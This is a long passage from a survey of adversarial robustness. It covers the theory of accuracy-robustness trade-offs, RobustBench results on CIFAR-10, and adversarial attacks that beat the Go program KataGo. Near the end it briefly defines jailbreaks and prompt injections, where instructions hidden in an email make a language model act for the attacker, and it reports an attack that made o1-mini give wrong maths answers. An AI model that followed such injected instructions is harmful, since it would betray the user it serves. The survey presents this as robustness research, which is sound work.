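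Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question both conclusions. They built robust and non-robust image sets by the same matching method and trained networks on them in four ways, one with labels and three without, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. For each training method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust images and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. Li and colleagues conclude that fragile patterns are shortcuts that work for one way of training and give a model little information about the image.

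This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it, because researchers usually attack classifiers that learn from labels, and for those classifiers the patterns do predict the label. The more damaging finding of Li and colleagues is that networks trained on the supposedly robust images showed only limited robustness under AutoAttack, a more reliable set of attacks. The evidence that fragile patterns exist is therefore stronger than the evidence that removing them from the data makes a model robust.

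Even if such patterns are common, accuracy and robustness need not conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which ordinary training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Accuracy and robustness conflict only if the robust features are not enough to determine the label.

### Fragility from crowded representations

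Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause of adversarial examples inside the network. In their account, a feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, and a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference is small and the network learns to suppress it.

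An attacker can make the interference add up. If 100 unrelated features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, activating each of them by 0.1 raises the target by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, although each contributes only 0.005. Many tiny changes also combine into a large one in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, but here the weakness comes from how the network stores information.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks pack more features into the same space when fewer features occur together. Vulnerability generally rose with this packing, called superposition, except for a dip when features were arranged in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in ResNet18, a full-sized image network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which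 break a network's activity down into features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust networks more accurately. Images altered by PGD also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the network's last stage.

They also propose an explanation for the mislabelled images, which they did not test. In their account, an attack towards "cat" works by activating combinations of useful features that interfere with one another, so a network trained on the resulting images learns something real about cats. They had no way to change the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so they could not tell how much of its vulnerability superposition causes.

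The bound of Tsipras and colleagues applies to a classifier of any size. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, however, robustness lowers accuracy because the network has to represent fewer features. This trade-off, which Gorton and Lewis call unavoidable, depends on the network's capacity. A network large enough to represent its features without overlap would presumably avoid it.

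### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a classifier can be both accurate and robust on standard image datasets. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such a distribution, they construct a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the nearest member.

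Let x be a dog, and suppose an attacker moves it to x′, a distance of less than r. Then x′ is less than r from the nearest dog, because x is itself a dog. Any member z of another class is at least 2r from x, so

distance(x′, z) ≥ distance(x, z) − distance(x, x′) > 2r − r = r

The nearest class is still "dog", so the classifier is right on every input and under every change smaller than r. Its standard accuracy and robust accuracy are both 100%.

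Yang and colleagues then measured ℓ∞ distances in four datasets. These included SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
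| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

A few duplicated or very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are exceptions to this pattern. For CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212, so r = 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in these tasks and attribute it to current training methods.

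### Why the two theorems are compatible

No distribution can meet the conditions of both theorems. If the classes are r-separated and r is larger than ε, the nearest-class classifier is perfect under attack, which contradicts the bound of Tsipras and colleagues. Their task is not r-separated because its classes overlap. Gaussian features can take any value, so any combination of weak features can occur in either class, and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Two inputs with different labels can therefore be arbitrarily close. Their attacker can also move an input from the average of one class to the average of the other, whereas the proof for separated classes assumes an attacker who can move it less than half the gap between the classes.

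The disagreement is thus about which of the two cases real photographs resemble. Distances within a finite dataset cannot settle it, because examples from different classes would be far apart even in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the version with 10,000 weak features. Two examples from different classes differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4. With so many features, at least one of these differences will almost certainly exceed 4. The chance that the sample contains any such pair with no difference above 4 is below one in a billion.

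The distance between classes in this sample would be more than 60 times the attack radius of 0.06, whereas the ratio in CIFAR-10 is about 7. Yet a classifier with 99% standard accuracy on the task cannot exceed 19% robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the full distribution, while their measurements cover only a sample. They argue that any close pairs of images from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so a classifier could still be accurate and robust on those sets. Such a classifier does exist, since the nearest-class construction works for any fixed collection of well-separated images. But the construction requires knowing the class of every image, including the test images. A developer has only the training images, and the theorem does not guarantee that a new photograph of a dog will be nearer to the training dogs than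 to the training cats.

As a proof of concept, Yang and colleagues also built neural networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of these datasets, so networks can represent such a classifier. Learning one from limited data is harder. The robust accuracy of their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was about 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

### How far robustness moves the best boundary

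*On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) compares the most accurate classifier with the most robust one on tasks with two classes, with no limit on how complex a classifier may be. The most accurate one, known as the Bayes classifier, always picks the more likely class for the input. The most robust one minimises robust error at radius ε.

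Morris and colleagues measure "geometric accuracy" by the Hausdorff distance between the most accurate (Bayes) classifier and the robust one. For each point that one classifier assigns to the first class, there is a nearest point that the other assigns to that class, and the Hausdorff distance is the largest of these gaps in either direction. They prove that, within any bounded region, this distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε if the boundary is smooth. Weakening the attacker (reducing ε) therefore brings the robust boundary back towards the most accurate one at a known rate. The proof assumes that the likelihoods of the two classes vary continuously and that the difference between them grows steadily on either side of the boundary.

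But geometric accuracy differs from standard accuracy. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, a typical input lies only about 0.03 from the averaging classifier's boundary in the ℓ∞ norm, so moving that boundary by 0.06, the size of the attack, could cause nearly all of one class to be misclassified. The bound in the earlier theorem covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues present the theorem as a result about linear classifiers and suggest that more flexible ones do better. Flexibility therefore does not explain the difference. The task falls outside the assumptions of Morris and colleagues because its strong feature takes only two values.

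Their guarantee is also weak for images. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d if the other properties of the data stay fixed. When the classifier must learn from examples, the proof requires on the order of ε^(−Cd) of them, with C between 1.5 and 3. Ignoring constant factors, that is more than 10¹⁵ examples for ε = 0.1 and only 10 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

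### When the true label changes within the radius

The usual formula for robust error requires a classifier to give every point within the radius the same label as the starting input. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is positive, and an attacker may change it by up to 1. The attacker can turn 0.3 into −0.5. A classifier that then answers "negative" is correct about −0.5, but its answer counts as a failure under the formula. By this measure, a classifier that labels every number correctly still fails on every number between −1 and 1.

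The difficulty is partly that "robust" has several meanings. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) distinguishes two that involve correctness. Under the first, a classifier must be correct at every point near an input. Under the second, it must classify the input correctly and give the same answer at every nearby point. The paper also mentions consistency, which requires only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it is correct. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly consistent but may be no more accurate than guessing.

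Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, suggest that much of the trade-off comes from the formula. Write p(x) for the true probabilities of the labels at input x, q(x) for the model's probabilities, and D for a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two definitions are:

usual robust error = E[ max over x′ near x of D( p(x), q(x′) ) ]

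self-consistent robust error = E[ max over x′ near x of D( p(x′), q(x′) ) ]

The new definition compares the model's answer at x′ with the truth at x′ instead of the truth at x. A model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere has no error under this definition, so the most accurate model is also the most robust.

Developers cannot minimise the new error directly, because they do not know the true probabilities at altered inputs. Pang and colleagues show that it is nevertheless tied to the usual one. Let C be the largest change in the true probabilities within the radius, averaged over inputs. If D obeys the triangle inequality, then

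|usual error − C| ≤ self-consistent error ≤ usual error + C

Reducing a large usual error therefore helps at first. Once it falls below C, reducing it further raises the minimum possible self-consistent error, because the model has become smoother than the truth. In a one-dimensional example with C of about 0.12, the self-consistent error began to rise when the usual error fell to roughly that value.

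This definition also removes the conflict in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. After the attack, the weak features usually make the other label more probable, so a classifier that switches its answer is correct under the new definition. That may be reasonable for a statistical task but is less convincing for the altered dog image of Ilyas and colleagues. A person still sees a dog, and an attacker who gets the answer "cat" has fooled the system. The data do not supply true probabilities for images that never occur naturally, so someone has to decide what the correct label is.

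In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied excessive invariance, using people's judgments to decide the true labels. A model is excessively invariant when its prediction stays the same even though a small change to the input has altered the true label. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but models with this fault still classify it as a 3.

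To find such changes, they took 100 MNIST test digits and moved each towards a similar training image of a different digit. A change succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the automated method succeeded on 21% of the digits and editing by hand on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

They then examined a network with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. For 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. Among digits altered within that limit, the network agreed with people on 60% of those altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was valid, but it also kept the network's answer the same when an alteration made people read a different digit, and that answer was then wrong.

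A smaller radius solves only part of the problem, because the model may then fail on larger changes that don't alter the true label. A better measure of distance would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify every input correctly by comparing it with labelled examples.

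These results also show that, even when classes are well separated, a classifier can meet the formal standard of perfect accuracy and robustness and still misread altered images. The MNIST classes are 0.737 apart, so the nearest-class classifier is perfectly robust on the dataset up to a radius of about 0.368. Yet people changed their reading of more than a fifth of the digits at a radius of 0.3. The altered digits lie between the classes, where the dataset has no images but people can still recognise a number.

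The MNIST radii are about ten times the 8/255 that researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict on more complex images, but said in 2020 that models for those tasks were not yet robust enough for it to appear. Their experiment therefore does not show that true labels change within the usual CIFAR-10 radius. A loss of accuracy at that radius may have other causes, including reliance on fragile patterns and the difficulty of learning a robust classifier from limited data.

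## What robustness costs in accuracy in trained image classifiers

Researchers have to measure how much accuracy a real network loses when it is trained to resist attack, because the theorems do not determine it. Most measurements use CIFAR-10 and allow changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Many of them appear on RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers. The ordinarily trained network listed there labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and none under attack. The top-ranked network labels 93.68% correctly without an attack and 73.71% under one. This network is robust with little loss of standard accuracy, but an attacker can still change its labels on a fifth of all test images from right to wrong.

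### How RobustBench measures robustness

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model labels it correctly under every attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, searches for changes that raise the usual training loss.
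- A targeted version of Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels. It uses a loss that stays the same if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant, a trick that can otherwise make gradients vanish.
- Fast Adaptive Boundary looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label.
- Square Attack tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's outputs.

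The attacks in AutoAttack need no tuning, so designers cannot make their defence look better by tuning them badly. *RobustBench*, the benchmark's own paper, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all previously published robust accuracies. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews this work, describes overestimates of robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points as common.

AutoAttack's designers fixed it in advance, so it is not an adaptive attack. RobustBench's front page, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, explains that adaptive attacks take too long and cannot be standardised. The maintainers instead restrict which models may enter, to keep out defences that only make gradients useless. They also invite outsiders to attack the models, and list the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each.

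Those outside attacks have changed the ranking. A 2024 method called MeanSparse adds an operation to the top-ranked network that suppresses small variations in its internal activity. Under AutoAttack, this appeared to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the figure to 73.10%, erasing the apparent gain. The robust accuracy of a 2021 defence built on another leading network similarly fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers also used images made to fool that network.

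### The record on CIFAR-10

The table gives the entry with the highest robust accuracy from each year. An entry's robust accuracy is its lowest accuracy under any listed attack, and its year is that of the publication RobustBench cites.

| Year | Training images beyond CIFAR-10's own | Standard accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 94.78 | 0.0 |
| 2018 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
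| 2019 | Unlabelled images | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | Images from outside the dataset | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Images from outside the dataset | 92.23 | 66.56 |
| 2022 | Images from outside the dataset | 91.58 | 65.79 |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Between 2018 and 2024, standard accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points and robust accuracy by 29.7, so developers were not just exchanging one for the other. A robust model's loss in standard accuracy depends on the model it is compared with. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who trained the 2024 network, put the best standard accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model at about 100%, some 6 points above their own. For WideResNet-28-10, a standard convolutional design, the ranking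 lists an ordinary version with 94.78% standard accuracy and a robust one with 92.44%. The robust version was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, so the loss on equal data would probably be larger than 2.3 points.

The 2024 network still ranked first on RobustBench in April 2026, but none of the 99 entries came from a paper published after 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported 95.76% standard and 74.97% robust accuracy. They measured these figures themselves with AutoAttack. Their network was not in the ranking, so RobustBench had not confirmed the result.

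The gap is wider on harder tasks. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the top-ranked network on RobustBench has 75.22% standard accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

### Splitting robust error into two parts

An attacker can succeed on an image either because the model already gets it wrong or because the model gets it right but a small change moves it across a decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this into an identity:

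robust error = standard error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. On RobustBench, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a standard error of 12.86% and a boundary error of at least 43.10%, for a total robust error of at least 55.96%. The last two figures are lower bounds because a stronger attack might find more failures.

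Zhang and colleagues built a training method on this identity, called TRADES. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let f(x) be a score whose sign is the model's answer. TRADES chooses the model that minimises

E[ φ( y·f(x) ) + max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x)·f(x′)/λ ) ]

Here φ is a decreasing function, such as log(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The product y·f(x) is positive when the answer is correct, so the first term reduces ordinary errors. The product f(x)·f(x′) is positive when the model gives the same answer to the original and altered inputs, so the second term pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The second term doesn't use the true label, whereas the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues does.

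The setting λ controls the balance. A smaller λ penalizes disagreement between the two answers more heavily. For more than two classes, developers usually multiply the second term by a weight β, and raising β has the same effect as reducing λ.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier has no standard error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input into the next strip. A classifier that always outputs "+1" has a standard and robust error of 50%. TRADES approaches the most accurate classifier as λ grows and the constant one as λ shrinks. The true label in this example changes within the attack radius, so the trade-off depends on the usual definition of robust error, which Pang and colleagues dispute.

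On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a TRADES network with the same design as Mądry and colleagues' network. Its standard error is 15.08%, which is 2.2 points higher than theirs, but its boundary error is 31.84%, which is 11.3 points lower. Its robust accuracy is 53.08%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported about 57% using weaker attacks.

A heavier weight on the second term does not always buy more robustness. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate, with five values of β:

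| Weight β | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy (%) | 95.21 | 94.35 | 94.07 | 93.39 | 93.07 |
| Robust accuracy (%) | 71.22 | 71.31 | 71.06 | 70.98 | 70.69 |

Raising the weight β from 2 to 6 lowered standard accuracy by 2.1 points and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Earlier researchers had found that robust accuracy was highest at β = 5 for WideResNets. A developer who copied that setting would have lost almost two points of standard accuracy without gaining robust accuracy, so some of the loss in standard accuracy that papers report may come from a badly chosen β.

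### Why robust learning needs more data

The number of training images also limits robustness. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a task with two classes and d features. The average input is a vector θ for one class and −θ for the other, and every feature has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A classifier can estimate θ by reversing the sign of the training examples from the second class and then averaging all the examples. To classify a new input, it multiplies each feature by the estimated value for that feature and adds the products. The sign of the sum determines the class.

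For example, let d = 10,000, let every entry of θ be +1 or −1, and let σ = 5. A single training example gives a very noisy estimate of θ, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up 10,000 features. The total favors the correct label by about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

An attacker who can change each feature by 0.25 can make the noise in the estimate add up. Moving every feature against its learned value shifts the total by about 10,200, which leaves the classifier right only about half the time. Averaging ten training examples removes enough noise to reduce this shift to about 3,800, and the classifier is then almost always right even under attack.

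Schmidt and colleagues prove that, when σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, one example is enough for 99% standard accuracy, and a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, no learning method can achieve robust accuracy much better than guessing.

The number of examples needed for robustness also depends on how the data is distributed. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a linear classifier still needs many examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 needs only one. This may explain why robustness was easier to achieve on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

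Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On test images, it had about 87% standard accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found this gap between training and test images.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a more extreme case. Each input has several large features, all +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always matches the label. A randomly chosen rule also determines the label from the combination of large features. A classifier can be perfectly accurate by using only the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase it. A robust classifier has to rely on the rule, and the training examples give no information about the labels of combinations they don't include.

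With 50,000 training examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, this construction needs only 23 features. The 22 large features have about 4.2 million combinations, of which the training examples cover at most 1.2%. Averaged over the possible rules, any learning method has less than 51% robust accuracy, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. The labels of photographs do not follow random rules, so the result does not predict how much data CIFAR-10 requires. Prach and Lampert also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and concluded that the networks' robust accuracy depended mainly on the amount of training data.

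### Unlabelled and synthetic images

Labelled photographs are expensive, but robust training can also use unlabelled ones. The second term of the TRADES loss needs no labels, and an existing classifier can supply approximate labels for the first. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues used unlabelled images to reach 59.53% robust accuracy, 6.5 points more than the TRADES network, although they also used a different WideResNet.

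Later work used image generators trained on CIFAR-10. Their output contains no new photographs, and RobustBench doesn't count it as extra data, but it provides millions of different training images, so the classifier can't simply memorise a small set. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only real images, it had 77.16% standard accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under forty steps of PGD. With 90% synthetic images, these rose to 94.40% and 73.77%.

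Accuracy and robustness both rose by about 17 points, so a shortage of data had been lowering both. Vision transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a convolutional network.

### Separating data, model size and objective

Entries on RobustBench usually differ in several ways, but a few pairs differ in little more than one. The table shows the differences in percentage points. All the comparisons use RobustBench figures except the one by Wu and colleagues.

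| What changed | What stayed the same | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective: TRADES instead of the method of Mądry and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 images only | −2.2 | +9.0 |
| Objective: a new loss function from 2024 | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million synthetic images | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Data: images from outside the dataset (2020) | WideResNet-70-16 | +5.8 | +8.7 |
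| Data: 90% synthetic images instead of none (Wu and colleagues) | Vision transformer, length of training | +17.2 | +16.9 |
| Size: WideResNet-70-16 instead of an 18-layer network (2021) | 100 million synthetic images | +1.4 | +7.6 |

In these comparisons, more data and a larger network each raised both standard and robust accuracy, though the larger network mainly helped robustness. The changes to the training objective raised robust accuracy but somewhat lowered standard accuracy. The comparisons are not perfectly controlled, because the papers also differ in details such as when training stops.

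A larger network seems to add little robustness until there is enough data to train it. In the 2020 work, a WideResNet-70-16 trained without outside images was only 0.3 points more robust than a somewhat smaller WideResNet-34-20. With outside images, it was 3.1 points more robust than a much smaller WideResNet-28-10.

*The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reaches a different ranking. Across many image models, ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by about 3.2% on average, while a model ten times as large lowered it by about 13.4%. But the attacks were random changes, masks, altered objects, common corruptions and changes of style. None searched for the worst change within a radius, so the figures are weak evidence about robust accuracy as RobustBench measures it.

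### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted formulas to the resulting loss. One of them has the form

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, so better image generators also lower the predicted loss.

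The formulas helped Bartoldson and colleagues use computing power more efficiently. They imply that the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, and that the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. With the same amount of computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and its robust accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher. With more computation, they trained the network that reached 73.71% robust accuracy.

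Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors common in 2024. The record network took more than 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extends the fitted curve across almost nine powers of ten. It also applies to only one family of networks and one training method. A better design or method could follow a different curve.

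To find out why a ceiling might exist, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of the research team label the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their network. On average, they labelled 64% correctly, 25 percentage points lower than for the unaltered versions. If people labelled all of the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%.

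Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered images invalid because people could no longer reliably see the original class. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, usually because the image now appeared to show a different object. The rest were too ambiguous to label. As Tramèr and colleagues expected, attacks on more robust networks can change what people see even within the usual CIFAR-10 radius, though only for a few per cent of test images.

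Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and the estimate for people is 96.46%. Invalid images therefore explain some of the network's shortfall in robust accuracy, but it still trails people by about 17 points.

The match between the predicted ceiling and the human figure is weaker evidence than it looks. AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network, so the human figure of 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack aimed at them. A future network near the ceiling would also face different altered images. The human figure comes from a very small sample of three researchers, all of whom knew the purpose of the study.

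### Recent attempts to ease the conflict

Wu and colleagues' 2025 result comes from a different architecture, 50 million synthetic images and much longer training. They improved on the previous record they cite, the 2023 entry, by 2.5 points in standard accuracy and 3.9 in robust accuracy. When they trained their smaller transformer for 2,000 passes, about as long as a leading WideResNet, it was only 0.2 points more robust than that record. Most of the gain in robustness came from using a larger transformer and training for 10,000 passes.

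Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, start with a network already trained on ImageNet and adversarially train only the 5% of parameters for which the loss under attack has the largest gradients. The other parameters keep their values from training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, one vision transformer trained this way scored 3.0 points higher in standard accuracy and 2.8 points higher under twenty-step PGD than with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters.

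They tested the method with PGD, AutoAttack and another standard attack, none designed specifically for this method. The risk of a misleading result is smaller than for MeanSparse, because the method adds nothing to the finished network that could hide its gradients. The evidence that these parameters matter specifically for robustness is less convincing. Setting them to zero in an adversarially trained network reduced accuracy under PGD from 43.6% to 3.7%, but standard accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%. The original 43.6% is also far below the record, so the method might not improve a network trained on millions of synthetic images.

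Other researchers weaken the training attack on selected images. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) selects those that the network labels correctly but mislabels under an attack a tenth of the usual size. Weakening the training attack on these images hardly affected robustness, and it improved standard accuracy at an appropriate setting. Weakening it on the other images reduced robustness considerably. Some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training may therefore come from demanding robustness on images where the network cannot learn it.

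In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) instead encourage the network's internal response to change in proportion to the size of the alteration, as long as the label stays the same. On fairly small networks, they report better standard and robust accuracy than twelve earlier methods. They tested their method with AutoAttack, which they call adaptive although its attacks are fixed in advance.

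### When adversarial examples raise standard accuracy

Training on altered images can also improve accuracy on ordinary ones. In a 2014 paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network on a mixture of ordinary MNIST digits and digits altered by their one-step attack. The network made slightly fewer mistakes on unaltered test digits than one trained only on ordinary digits. They saw this as regularisation, which means keeping a network from fitting accidental details of its training set.

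RobustBench's front page also lists better generalisation among the uses of research on small perturbations, and cites Xie and colleagues (2019), who introduced AdvProp. Many image networks rescale the activity in each layer using averages taken over a batch of images. Altered images produce different averages from ordinary ones, so a single set suits neither kind well. During training, AdvProp keeps a separate set for each kind but trains the same main parameters on both. After training, the network uses only the set for ordinary images.

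The aim explains much of the difference from ordinary adversarial training. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy kept ordinary digits in the training objective, and AdvProp uses altered images mainly as extra training data. A network trained by either method can still use an accurate pattern that an attacker could reverse. Mądry and colleagues trained only on altered images, where a network that relied on such patterns would have a high loss.

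*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains one copy of a network on ordinary images and another on altered ones, and regularly averages their parameters. Unlike AdvProp's, its final network must handle both kinds of image in use, so the method cannot discard what the network learned for the altered ones.

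## Whether more capable language models and game players are harder to fool

More data and larger networks made image classifiers both more accurate and more robust. In other fields, ordinary performance has risen much further. Go programs beat the best human players, and language models write software and answer graduate-level science questions. If accuracy and robustness were the same goal, these systems should be unusually hard to fool.

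### Substitutes for standard and robust accuracy

Go programs and language models do more than sort inputs into classes, so researchers need substitutes for standard and robust accuracy. They replace standard accuracy with playing strength against ordinary opponents for Go programs, and with benchmark scores or helpfulness, such as the share of a user's tasks that the model completes, for language models. They replace robust accuracy with the share of attacks that fail.

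Most attacks on language models are jailbreaks or prompt injections. A jailbreak gets the model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in something the model reads while it works, such as an email, so that the model acts for the attacker instead of the user. Neither has a natural perturbation radius, because the attacker can write almost anything. As with images, the share of attacks that fail is only an upper estimate of robustness.

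An attack can also fail because the model is unable to do what the attacker wants, so a weak model may look robust. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make o1-mini answer maths problems with seven times the correct number. When the model did very little reasoning, the attack failed, probably because the model could not keep to the attacker's pattern. With a little more reasoning, the attack succeeded more often.

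### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a search explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program explores before each move.

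Go should be a favourable case for treating accuracy and robustness as one goal, because an attacker can only make legal moves and every ordinary opponent is already trying to win. No opponent can exploit a perfect player, just as the perfect classifier in the two-spheres task had no adversarial examples.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but not read its parameters. Their first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after using 0.13% of KataGo's training budget.

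Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The rule seems to have made KataGo slightly weaker. With 2,048 visits each, the protected version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

A new adversary exploits a different weakness by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and leaving it open to capture. It won all 1,048 games against the protected version playing without search, and 95.7% of games when that version used 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Against the original KataGo with 10 million visits, it won 72% of games. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

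The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but even amateurs beat the adversary. Players therefore can't all be ranked in a single order of strength. Playing strength is an average over ordinary opponents, just as standard accuracy is an average over ordinary inputs, so it can hide a weakness that those opponents rarely exploit. Human experts have also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

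### Three attempts to defend Go programs

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences by training new adversaries against each.

KataGo's developer had already introduced one of the defenses in December 2022, when a small fraction of KataGo's practice games began to start from hand-made positions that showed the ring attack. For another, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds alternating between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. They also trained a new program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, because KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn local patterns that fail on large rings.

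| Defence | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 512 | 81 |
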